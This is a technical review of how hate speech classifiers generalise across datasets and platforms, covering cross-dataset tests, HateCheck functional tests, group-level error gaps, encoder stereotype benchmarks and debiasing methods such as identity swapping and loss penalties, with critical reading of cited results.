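A test split measures how well a classifier handles comments collected by the same people, in the same way and at the same time as its training comments. Comments on another platform differ in all these respects, so the encoder that scores best on a public dataset may not perform best there. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, such test scores have severely overestimated how well classifiers handle future cases.

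One reason is that many researchers collect texts by keyword. Khurana and colleagues searched the training tweets of the Waseem dataset, which covers racism and sexism. Several tweets labeled "sexist" contained "Call me sexist" or "I'm not sexist". Only 64 tweets contained the word "black", and annotators had marked 11 of those as racist. A classifier that learns phrases like "Call me sexist" will do well on a random test split, which contains them too, but worse on a forum where sexist posts don't include them.

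People also swear differently on different platforms. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained a classifier on HateXplain alone, and it labelled an affectionate birthday tweet as sexist, apparently because of its swearwords. The same encoder trained on 13 datasets classified the tweet correctly. They also cite Florio and colleagues (2020), who found that hate speech classifiers were unreliable on texts from other periods.

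Classifiers may lose less performance when only the topic changes. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz tested classifiers on hate topics they had not been trained on, all within one dataset. On average, classifiers trained on other topics reached 96 percent of same-topic performance in English and 92 percent in Turkish. Gender and religion transferred best and sports worst.

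### Training on one dataset and testing on others

The usual check runs each fine-tuned classifier, unchanged, on datasets it has not seen. Some preparation comes first:

1. Reduce every dataset's labels to the same two classes and write down how. Antypas and Camacho-Collados, for instance, counted tweets from one offensive-language dataset as hate speech only if they insulted a group of people.
2. Delete texts that appear in more than one dataset. Researchers who search with similar keywords often find the same tweets, and a classifier may simply remember a duplicate.
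3. Fine-tune each encoder on dataset A with several seeds, and test every run on B with the threshold from A.
4. Fine-tune each encoder on B too, as a reference.

Let $F_{A \to B}$ be the macro F1 of a classifier trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. Most studies report the drop, $F_{A \to A} - F_{A \to B}$, but a drop can also occur because B is harder. The shortfall, $F_{B \to B} - F_{A \to B}$, avoids this problem by comparing two classifiers on the same texts.

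Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on a dataset of sexist tweets and got a macro F1 of 87 on its test split. The same classifier scored 52 on another Twitter dataset, mostly about sexism. BERTweet reached 85.5 on this second dataset when the training data included some of its tweets, so the dataset is not especially hard. Both datasets build on the Waseem collection, but the first uses new labels for those tweets, so different labelling rules may explain part of the drop.

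Khurana and colleagues found no tendency across six datasets for those with similar written definitions to transfer well to each other. Classifiers trained on a collection of texts that people wrote to fool a classifier did best everywhere, and recognised 90 percent of the hateful tweets in Davidson and 95 percent of the hateful posts in HateXplain. These figures count only the hate that a classifier catches, so a classifier that flags too much can also score well.

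Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) ran cross-dataset tests with BERT, ALBERT and two older methods on nine datasets. According to Khurana and colleagues' summary, how well a model transferred to other datasets depended on the model and the category it had to detect, and models that scored well on their own dataset's test split tended to transfer well. Categories such as "toxic" or "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech", probably because people express them with more predictable words.

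### Encoder differences against training-data differences

Antypas and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned four encoders of similar size, including TimeLMs, a RoBERTa further pretrained on tweets, separately on each training set. They tested every classifier on 12 Twitter datasets and on 171 new tweets from 2022 that one expert labelled. The table compares three kinds of training data: the single dataset that gave the best average score, a mix of the same size with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful tweets, and all the data (about 58,000 tweets). Scores are macro F1.

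| Encoder | 12 test sets: one dataset | 12 test sets: mix | 12 test sets: all data | New tweets: one dataset | New tweets: mix | New tweets: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |

When trained on all the datasets, the best and worst encoders are 2.8 points apart on the 12 test sets. Training on all the datasets instead of one adds between 9.6 and 11.8 points for every encoder. But the combined training data include tweets from each of the 12 collections, so most of these tests no longer measure transfer. On the new tweets, training on all the datasets adds only 0 to 4.4 points.

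The ranking of the encoders also depends on the test set. BERTweet had the highest score on seven of the 12 datasets, TimeLMs on four and BERT on one. RoBERTa led on none of them, but it led on the new tweets by almost eight points after training on a mix of only 1,146 tweets. That lead is weak evidence because only 20 of the new tweets are hateful, so each one changes the true positive rate by five points.

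A large gap between encoders can come from a handful of texts. On tweets about prejudice against East Asians, BERT scored 49.3 and TimeLMs 68.0 with all the training data. That test set contains 746 hateful tweets and 21 others, so a classifier that labels every tweet hateful also scores 49.3. TimeLMs scored 19 points higher because it correctly classified a few of the 21.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *PersonaHate*, using a cleaner design in which no training texts come from the test sets. They prompted eight generative models to write about 34 identity groups in the voices of varied personas, and used six automatic judges to label the texts. They then fine-tuned four encoders on 67,452 of these texts, half of them hateful, using five random seeds per encoder. The table gives F1 scores on four outside datasets.

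| Encoder | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| XLM-R | 86.8 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 66.4 |

HateBenchSet is machine-written, like the training data, and the encoders score within about two points of each other on it. On Davidson's tweets, their scores span 19 points. A developer who tested only on machine-written text would consider XLM-R as good as BERT, although it scores 14.6 points lower on Davidson's tweets. The encoders rank in the same order on all four datasets, with DeBERTa-v3 first, which is some of the better evidence that some encoders generalize better than others.

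The choice of training texts affected the score about as much as the choice of encoder. Trained on 10,000 texts about five identity groups, DeBERTa-v3 averaged 72.4 when one generative model wrote all the texts and 76.4 when eight models wrote them. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-v3 on the full data raised the score by 4.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers that other developers had already fine-tuned, and the order did change. A RoBERTa classifier from Cardiff University scored highest of the four on Davidson (90.8), but two versions of the Detoxify classifier beat it on Measuring Hate Speech (71.8 against 68.8). The Cardiff classifier was trained on 13 hate speech datasets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados, also at Cardiff, combined 13 datasets that include Davidson. If these are the same 13, the classifier had already seen many of the test tweets. It helps to check what a downloaded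 classifier was trained on before testing it.

### Harder splits of one dataset

Developers without a second dataset can make a harder test from the one they have. Züfle and colleagues did this by splitting data by cluster, and F1 for hateful Reddit comments fell sharply on the resulting test sets. For the hardest version, they fine-tuned an encoder with a small extra layer that compresses each text's classification vector to 50 numbers, then clustered these vectors with k-means, which groups nearby points. They put the cluster farthest from all the others into the test set first, then added its nearest neighbours until the set held 10 percent of the texts. Fine-tuning beforehand is essential, because vectors straight from pretraining did not give such hard splits.

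A poor score on the hard split might only mean that the remaining training texts are uninformative. To check this, Züfle and colleagues set aside a tenth of HateXplain before splitting. Classifiers trained on the hard split did about as well on the held-out texts as classifiers trained on a random split, so they had learned the task but failed on one region of the data. For RoBERTa, that region lay between the harmless and the hateful posts. Its F1 there was 47 for hateful posts, 38 for normal ones and 12 for offensive ones.

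These splits are a poor way to rank encoders. On random splits of HateXplain, HateBERT, BERT and RoBERTa scored between 64.1 and 66.3, and a smaller BERT scored 60.2. On the hard split, all four fell to or below the level of random guessing, so their order there means little. A split is also slightly harder for the encoder that produced it than for the others. Comparing BERT and RoBERTa on BERT's split therefore puts BERT at a disadvantage, and the vectors for the split should come from a third encoder.

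Simple properties of the texts explain only part of the difficulty. On HateXplain, F1 dropped further when the training and test texts shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51). On Reddit, the best predictor was how many categories of hate keywords were under-represented in the training texts (0.47). Züfle and colleagues recommend the splits for research and expect scores on them to understate performance in real use.

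### HateCheck

A classifier's score on real comments seldom shows why it did well or badly. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses short English sentences that each test one ability. The abilities come from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelt abuse, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

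Most HateCheck sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and if fewer than four agreed with the intended label of any sentence, the team removed its whole template. That left 3,728 sentences, 69 percent of them hateful. Multilingual HateCheck, the later version by Röttger and colleagues, has 25 to 27 tests per language.

They fine-tuned BERT once on the Davidson tweets and once on the Founta tweets, counting merely offensive tweets as non-hateful in both. The two classifiers had almost the same macro F1 on their own test splits, 70.8 and 70.3. On HateCheck they behaved quite differently:

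| Test | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% correct | 65.5% correct |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0% | 48.5% |
| Neutral sentences that name a group | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Positive sentences that name a group | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Replies that quote hate in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% |

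The Davidson classifier flagged about four in five harmless sentences that merely mentioned a group. Its test score gave no hint of this.

The results by target group use 421 sentences per group that differ only in the group they name:

| Target group | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% correct | 52.3% correct |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% |
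| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% |

These accuracies combine missed hate and wrong flags, but we can partly separate the two. Of the 421 sentences about each group, 325 are hateful. The Davidson classifier got 147 of the sentences about women right, so it caught at most 147 of the 325 hateful ones, or 45 percent. It got 291 right for trans people, the group with the next-lowest accuracy. At most 96 of those are harmless sentences, so it caught at least 195 of the hateful ones, or 60 percent.

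Both classifiers started from the same encoder, but the one trained on Davidson's data failed mainly on test cases about women, and the other mainly on cases about disabled people. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the training data matter. A plausible reason for the failures on women is that Davidson's annotators marked much abuse of women as offensive, which the classifier then learned to treat as non-hateful. In the reclaimed-slur test, it correctly classified all 15 harmless uses of the one slur for women, but none of the 32 harmless uses of two slurs for gay men.

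A good result on HateCheck proves little because its sentences are short, simple and explicit. A classifier that passes may still fail on sarcasm or a long argument, though failing HateCheck does show a real weakness. A classifier can also be poor even if it scores equally across groups. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6 and 80.8 percent for all seven groups, but it wrongly flagged 84 percent of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

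### The word "gay" in the HateBench repeat

In the original HateBench, Shen and colleagues measured how well existing detectors recognise hate speech written by generative models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* with nine detectors, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation services and several fine-tuned encoders. They generated new texts about 34 identity groups and had GPT-5-mini label them. Its labels matched human labels on 87.6 percent of a sample of 900 texts.

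Every detector except a BERT trained on HateXplain did badly on texts about gay people, mainly because they flagged texts that weren't hateful. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The HateXplain classifier had the lowest F1 of the nine detectors on the original benchmark, so this result is not a reason to recommend it.

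The original study had not shown this problem, and Becker and colleagues did not find it when they reran their analysis on the original results. They therefore attribute it to their own thresholds, which they had set separately for each detector to maximise F1. That explanation is plausible. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold with the highest F1 equals half of that F1, so it is never above 0.5 and is lower for weaker classifiers. As a threshold is lowered, the first harmless texts to be flagged are those with the highest scores, and earlier tests of Jigsaw's classifier found that these included texts about gay people.

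The exact counts deserve less trust because Becker and colleagues generated 486 texts per identity group, but Perspective supposedly flagged 595, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The direction of the error fits the older evidence on "gay" and "homosexual", but its size may not.

The repeat also shows that classifiers can rank differently on machine-written and human-written text. Perspective had an F1 of 0.819 on the original, machine-written HateBench texts, slightly ahead of the two Detoxify versions (0.802 and 0.811). On human-written comments, Perspective scored 0.484, behind both Detoxify versions (0.581 and 0.593).

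### Comparing identities within one template

Because HateCheck repeats the same 421 templates for all seven groups, a tester can compare each group with the others sentence by sentence. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, from November 2026, defines a group's excess error for this purpose. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the classifier gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$, and 0 otherwise. Over a set of templates $T$,

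$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right).$$

If a classifier misses "I really can't stand women like you" but catches the same sentence about each of the six other groups, the template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the sentence about Muslims, the template adds 5/6 instead. Calculating the sum separately for hateful and harmless templates shows how much more often the classifier misses hate against a group, or wrongly flags harmless sentences about it, than it does for the other groups. Resampling whole templates gives a confidence interval.

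The study tested four generative models and no fine-tuned encoder. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, but two missed a larger share of the hate against women than of the hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For the model with the larger gap, Hy4, the output on missed sentences often described them as personal dislike or an attack on an individual. In 22 of 30 missed templates, the output gave such a reason when the target was women but cited protected status when the same sentence targeted another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

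The method also works for encoders, and the published HateCheck results are enough for a rough version of it. When every group has the same templates, a group's excess error is its error rate minus the average of the other six groups' rates. For the Davidson classifier, the excess for women is 36 points, with both kinds of error combined. For the Founta classifier, it is 30 points for disabled people and 12 for women. With several seeds per encoder, $e_{tg}$ becomes the share of runs that misclassify the sentence.

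### What to measure again on a new platform

Public datasets can narrow the choice to two or three encoders. The rest requires recent comments from the platform itself, which its moderators have labelled by its own rules. On these comments, the developer should measure again:

- **The order of the remaining encoders.** Fine-tune each of them on the same platform data, or on the same public data if there are too few labels, and compare them with several seeds.
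- **The decision threshold.** A threshold from a dataset that is half toxic will rarely suit a platform where 8 percent of comments are. Maximising F1 alone can repeat the problem with "gay", so the rule should also cap the false positive rate for each group.
- **The false positive rate for each group.** Estimating a rate of 10 percent to within 3 points takes about 380 harmless comments per group.
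- **The true positive rate for each group.** If 8 percent of the comments about a group are toxic, finding 200 toxic ones means labelling about 2,500. Labelling more of the high-scoring comments is cheaper, but the calculation must then weight them down, and a sample of flagged comments alone can't reveal missed abuse.
- **HateCheck by target group.** This needs no new labels, though the developer should drop or relabel tests that contradict the platform's rules, for instance on reclaimed slurs.

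The developer will have to repeat these measurements as topics change. Zhang and colleagues tested two RoBERTa classifiers on hate that emerged around events such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The one trained on texts written to fool classifiers had an F1 of 75.0 on anti-Asian hate but 40.0 on ageism. Its overall F1 was 63.2, compared with 61.1 for the other, the Cardiff classifier. After further training on 540 machine-written examples about the new topics, the Cardiff classifier scored higher, 72.7 to 69.9.

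## Finding where a gap comes from and reducing it

Once a developer has confirmed that a group gap is larger than chance, its cause suggests how to reduce it. The encoder may have learned stereotyped associations during pretraining. The labelled comments may also teach them, as in the Wikipedia data, where more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A different encoder might help if pretraining is the cause, but if the comments are the cause, every encoder fine-tuned on them will tend to learn the same association.

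### Separating the two sources

The most direct test is a grid. The developer fine-tunes each of several encoders on each of several training sets and measures every classifier's gap on the same test comments. For encoder $e$, training set $d$ and seed $s$, the gap is

$$\Delta_{e,d,s} = \mu + a_e + b_d + c_{e,d} + \varepsilon_s,$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap, $a_e$ is what the encoder adds, $b_d$ is what the training set adds, $c_{e,d}$ is specific to the combination and $\varepsilon_s$ is seed noise. Two encoders, two training sets and five seeds take 20 runs. If $c_{e,d}$ is large, changing the data will help one encoder more than another.

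Earlier studies already cover parts of this grid. Röttger's team fine-tuned the same BERT on two tweet collections and got one classifier that failed mainly on sentences about women and another that failed mainly on sentences about disabled people. The comparison of 14 models varied the model on fixed data, and on HateXplain the gaps differed by no more than changing the random seed would produce.

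Many researchers have used a method that needs fewer resources. They score each encoder on a stereotype test before fine-tuning, measure the group gaps after fine-tuning, and calculate the correlation between the two. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the share of pairs in which the encoder rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely. StereoSet makes a similar comparison between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words in a context. On both tests, 0.5 means no preference. SEAT measures how much closer sentence vectors for one group are to certain attributes, such as pleasantness, than sentence vectors for another group are, and 0 means no difference.

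Elsafoury and colleagues scored three encoders on all three tests:

| Test | Attribute | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Gender | 0.541 | 0.580 | 0.606 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Race | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.527 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Religion | 0.590 | 0.714 | 0.771 |
| StereoSet | Gender | 0.599 | 0.607 | 0.663 |
| StereoSet | Race | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| StereoSet | Religion | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.642 |
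| SEAT | Gender | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.939 |
| SEAT | Race | 0.551 | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| SEAT | Religion | 0.430 | 0.491 | 0.126 |

Which encoder is the most biased depends on the test. On religion, RoBERTa is the most biased of the three by CrowS-Pairs and by far the least biased by SEAT. The scores also depend on the software. The team could not reproduce the published CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores with a newer version of the standard Hugging Face library.

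### Gaps on original and balanced comments

Elsafoury and colleagues then fine-tuned the three encoders on Civil Comments. They kept about 400,000 comments with identity labels from human annotators and used 40 percent for training. They trained each encoder for three epochs with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a limit of 61 tokens. Overall AUC was almost the same for all three, at 0.911 for ALBERT, 0.908 for RoBERTa and 0.902 for BERT.

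The marginalised groups were women, Black people, Asian people, Muslims and Jews, and the comparison groups were men, white people and Christians. The original test set had 21,000 comments that each mention a single group. Of the comments about Black people, 27 percent were toxic, compared with 20 percent for white people and 7 percent for Asian people. The balanced set added copies with the identity words exchanged, which evened out these shares and brought the total to 55,476 comments.

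| Attribute | Encoder | FPR gap, original | FPR gap, balanced | TPR gap, original | TPR gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| Gender | BERT | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.031 |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| Race | BERT | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.127 | 0.011 |
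| Religion | ALBERT | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Religion | RoBERTa | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.160 |

Counting the gaps in AUC, 19 of the 27 gaps shrank on the balanced set and eight grew. Only the test set changed, not the classifiers, though the researchers describe this as an improvement in fairness. The shrinking gaps show that much of the original difference came from what people write about each group. RoBERTa's true positive gap for race fell from 0.127 to 0.011 once every racial group appeared in the same sentences.

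The increase in the religion gap is harder to explain. On the balanced set, a gap can only come from the identity words or from faulty swaps, so RoBERTa's gap of 0.160 suggests that it catches the same abuse at quite different rates depending on the religion named. In the original comments, some other difference, such as more explicit insults in comments about one religion, may have partly offset this effect.

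A small gap for race could hide a problem, because the rate for Black and Asian people is an average. If a classifier wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless comments about Black people, 5 percent of those about Asian people and 10 percent of those about white people, the measured gap would be zero.

### Correlations from three points

For each encoder, the researchers correlated the balanced gaps with the CrowS-Pairs scores and with two measures of imbalance in the training data. "Selection bias" is the difference between the marginalised and non-marginalised groups in the share of comments about them that are toxic. "Overamplification bias" is the difference in the number of comments about them, divided by the largest such difference.

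| Encoder | Source of bias | Correlation with FPR gap | Correlation with TPR gap | Correlation with AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | CrowS-Pairs | 0.466 | 0.999 | 0.233 |
| ALBERT | selection | 0.984 | 0.633 | 0.911 |
| ALBERT | overamplification | 0.988 | 0.613 | 0.921 |
| BERT | CrowS-Pairs | −0.536 | 0.819 | −0.369 |
| BERT | selection | −0.037 | 0.418 | 0.150 |
| BERT | overamplification | −0.011 | 0.395 | 0.175 |
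| RoBERTa | CrowS-Pairs | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.555 |
| RoBERTa | selection | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa | overamplification | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.995 |

Each of these correlations is computed from only three points (gender, race and religion), so even those that look very strong may be due to chance. For three points from normal distributions with no real relationship, the probability that a correlation exceeds $\rho$ in absolute value is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho$, so half of such correlations will exceed 0.71 by chance. In the table, 14 of the 27 do, which is about what chance alone would give. A correlation must be at least 0.997 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only ALBERT's 0.999 reaches that.

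Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that overamplification matters most, partly because its coefficients are higher. But the two data measures rise in almost equal steps from gender to race to religion, so they are nearly the same predictor and their correlations are bound to be similar. The difference between 0.984 and 0.988 is not evidence that one matters more than the other.

The correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and true positive gaps is about 0.78 across the nine points pooled from the three encoders. Without the point for RoBERTa on religion, it drops to about 0.49, which is not significant with eight points.

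The design also can't separate the two sources. Religion has both the highest CrowS-Pairs score for every encoder and the largest imbalance in the training data, so either source could equally well explain a large gap for religion. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), Elsafoury's summary of her doctoral research, reports that the correlations measured there were mostly not statistically significant and suggests using causal methods instead.

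### Other evidence on pretraining

Several other groups found little connection between stereotype tests and how models behave on later tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) reported in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that tests of a model's internal associations don't correlate with bias in applications. According to Elsafoury and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2022) and Kaneko and colleagues (2022) also found no strong evidence of an effect on later tasks. But Steed and colleagues (2022) found a positive correlation, which they attributed to cultural patterns that appear in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data.

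Elsafoury and colleagues object that these studies mostly used one stereotype test or one fairness measure, and that they tested on unbalanced comments. This reasonable objection could explain why the studies missed a real link, but Elsafoury and colleagues' evidence for a link is too weak to overturn the earlier results.

A weak correlation with stereotype tests doesn't show that pretraining is harmless, because the tests may measure the wrong thing. A better experiment changes the pretraining text and keeps the labelled data fixed, as Feng and colleagues (2023) did in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained language models on politically left-leaning or right-leaning text, then fine-tuned them to detect hate speech. The models given left-leaning text were better at recognising hate against minorities, such as Black and LGBTQ people, while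 those given right-leaning text were better at recognising hate against dominant groups, such as white people and men. Since only the extra pretraining differed, it must have caused this difference.

Pretraining can shift group gaps, at least when someone deliberately trains an encoder on one-sided text. Ordinary encoders differ less from one another than these skewed ones do, and developers can't use the correlation studies to predict their classifier's gaps from a stereotype score. Changing the labelled data has had larger effects.

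### Changing the training data

To reduce gaps between groups, Elsafoury and colleagues recommend training on identity-swapped data. For each training comment about one group, they added copies about the other groups under the same attribute, with the same toxicity label, so that every group appeared in the same contexts and had the same share of toxic comments. They also tried adding reworded copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments about each group were toxic, and they tried combining the two methods.

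Each cell in the table below lists values for ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, in that order. The gaps are true positive gaps on the balanced test set. The AUCs are lower than the earlier ones, presumably because they were also measured on that set.

| Change | AUC | Gap for religion | Gap for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 / 0.830 / 0.851 | 0.109 / 0.063 / 0.160 | 0.002 / 0.002 / 0.011 |
| Identity-swapped copies | 0.848 / 0.837 / 0.873 | 0.011 / 0.011 / 0.003 | 0.001 / 0.019 / 0.038 |
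| Extra toxic comments | 0.816 / 0.817 / 0.842 | 0.058 / 0.049 / 0.071 | 0.026 / 0.018 / 0.011 |
| Both | 0.803 / 0.810 / 0.825 | 0.002 / 0.001 / 0.004 | 0.002 / 0.002 / 0.006 |

The religion column comes closest in this study to the grid described above. With ordinary data, the three encoders' gaps differ by up to 0.097. After training on swapped copies, they differ by at most 0.008, and each encoder's gap is smaller by 0.052 to 0.157. On this measure, changing the data had a larger effect than changing the encoder.

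The effect of swapped copies varied by encoder. They narrowed ALBERT's gaps for race but widened RoBERTa's, from 0.011 to 0.038 in the true positive rate and from 0.003 to 0.018 in the false positive rate. They also widened BERT's true positive rate gap for race. The study reports single values without the spread across seeds, so some of these changes may be noise.

Adding the swapped copies did not hurt performance, and RoBERTa's AUC rose by 0.022. But the copies also enlarged the training set from about 160,000 comments to 382,212, so three epochs included more than twice as many updates. Adding toxic comments lowered AUC for all three encoders. A classifier trained on comments that are half toxic will flag too many when only 10 to 20 percent of the test comments are toxic.

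The bigger problem is that the test set came from the same swapping procedure as the training set. A classifier that learns to ignore identity words is almost guaranteed to do well on such a test. Wang and colleagues instead tested swapped training on ordinary comments, where the comments about each group differ. For race, as described earlier, BERT's swap score improved greatly while both error gaps widened. For gender, the gap in missed toxic comments fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points, but the gap in false positives rose from almost zero to 2.0. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Developers who use swapped data should therefore also measure the gaps on unswapped comments.

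Swapping identity terms is also error-prone. Elsafoury and colleagues first trained a generative model to rewrite the comments, and it scored 0.9 on ROUGE-2, a measure of overlap with a reference text. The score was high because the two versions of a comment share nearly all their words, but when they read the output, many of the changes were wrong or missing. They switched to fixed word replacements for race and religion and a separate tool for gender. In one comment, the gender tool turned "sir" into "mademoiselle".

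Researchers disagree about whether to swap group names in toxic comments. Garg and colleagues (2019) swapped them only in harmless comments, reasoning that a comment may be toxic because of a stereotype that applies to one group and makes no sense for another. Elsafoury and colleagues reply that the most common words in toxic and harmless comments about each group are nearly the same. But their own lists weaken this argument, because "terrorists" is among the ten most common words in toxic comments about Muslims but not in harmless ones, and "supremacists" is common in comments about white people. Replacing "white" in "white supremacists" changes what the comment is about, so the copied label may be wrong.

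As a final check, they calculated how much the toxicity score changes when the identity changes:

$$\text{SenseScore} = \left|\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\right)\right|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the swapped version of $x$. Training on swapped copies reduced BERT's score for race from 0.030 to 0.003 and RoBERTa's from 0.024 to 0.006. The formula averages before it takes the absolute value, however, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that a female identity always adds $\delta$ to the score. Comments about men go up when swapped, and comments about women go down. With the 3,716 comments about men and 6,046 about women in the original test set, pooling both directions would make three quarters of the effect disappear. The swap score that Wang's team used takes the absolute value for each text and avoids this.

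### Adding penalties to the loss

A developer can also leave the comments unchanged and modify the training loss. The new loss keeps the usual term for wrong labels and adds a penalty for behaviour that leads to group gaps.

One such penalty discourages the classifier from relying on identity words. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measure a word's importance $\phi(w,x)$ as the change in the classifier's output when the word is removed from the text. With $\mathcal{W}$ for the list of identity words, training minimises

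$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap \mathcal{W}} \phi(w,x)^2.$$

If removing "Muslim" lowers a comment's toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.68, the word's importance is 0.22 and the penalty is $0.22^2\alpha \approx 0.048\alpha$. To reduce the penalty, the classifier must base its score on the rest of the comment.

Adversarial training works differently. A second small network tries to predict the group from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. With $g$ for the encoder, $h$ for the toxicity head and $h_{adv}$ for the second network, the objective is

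$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{h_{adv}}\; L_{\text{task}} - L_{adv}.$$

A third option would penalise the error gap itself, but small groups make this difficult. A batch of 32 training comments from Civil Comments contains only about one that mentions religion, and that comment is rarely toxic, so each training step has almost no data for estimating the gap in true positive rates.

Jin and colleagues tested the word-importance penalty on RoBERTa-base with two hate speech datasets, one from Gab and one from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured false positives on 77,000 template sentences and added up how far each identity word's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The penalty reduced this sum from 20.0 to 4.2 for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 3.8 for the Stormfront classifier. F1 dropped from 49.6 to 43.4 on Gab and from 53.7 to 51.5 on Stormfront. In another experiment,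 which used half the Gab data, the penalty did not lower F1.

Adversarial training failed here, producing collapsed classifiers. This is probably because the words that reveal the group also carry much of the information about hate, so hiding the group removes information the toxicity head needs.

The penalty also failed to reduce dialect bias on the Davidson tweets. When it was applied to words common in African-American English, the classifier flagged 23.4 percent of a large collection of tweets in that dialect, up from 21.2 percent. The researchers treated all of these tweets as harmless. Setting the vectors of the same words to zero before fine-tuning raised the share to 37.6 percent.

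### Six methods and explanation-based training

Wang and colleagues compared six established methods for reducing bias, using BERT and Civil Comments. Group balancing evens out the number of training texts per group, and group-class balancing also takes the toxicity label into account. The third method adds copies of training texts with the identity terms swapped. The other three change the training itself: one adds extra dropout, one penalizes attention that concentrates on a few words, and one, causal debiasing, is meant to separate the causes of the label from associations with groups.

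The gap columns give each method's disparity in missed toxic comments, calculated as the sum of the groups' distances from their average. The accuracy figures are for race, gender and religion, in that order.

| Method | Race | Gender | Religion | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.9 | 78.4 / 88.1 / 85.9 |
| Group balancing | 10.5 | 5.4 | 30.3 | 79.3 / 87.3 / 86.8 |
| Group-class balancing | 10.6 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 78.0 / 87.0 / 85.8 |
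| Identity-swapped copies | 18.5 | 7.6 | 24.1 | 76.8 / 86.7 / 84.8 |
| Dropout | 10.8 | 3.5 | 27.2 | 78.5 / 88.2 / 85.0 |
| Attention penalty | 11.7 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 79.2 / 87.7 / 84.9 |
| Causal debiasing | 8.0 | 10.7 | 30.5 | 78.8 / 86.2 / 86.4 |

All six methods reduced the disparity for gender, but five increased it for race, so the benefit is not very reliable. None changed accuracy by more than two points. For gender, the disparity in false positives started at 0.03 and grew under every method.

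Wang and colleagues then tried training with penalties based on explanation methods, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction. The word-importance penalty of Jin and colleagues is one example. Other versions calculate a word's score from the attention weights, or from how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's vector. For most versions, Wang and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and chose among them by the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data.

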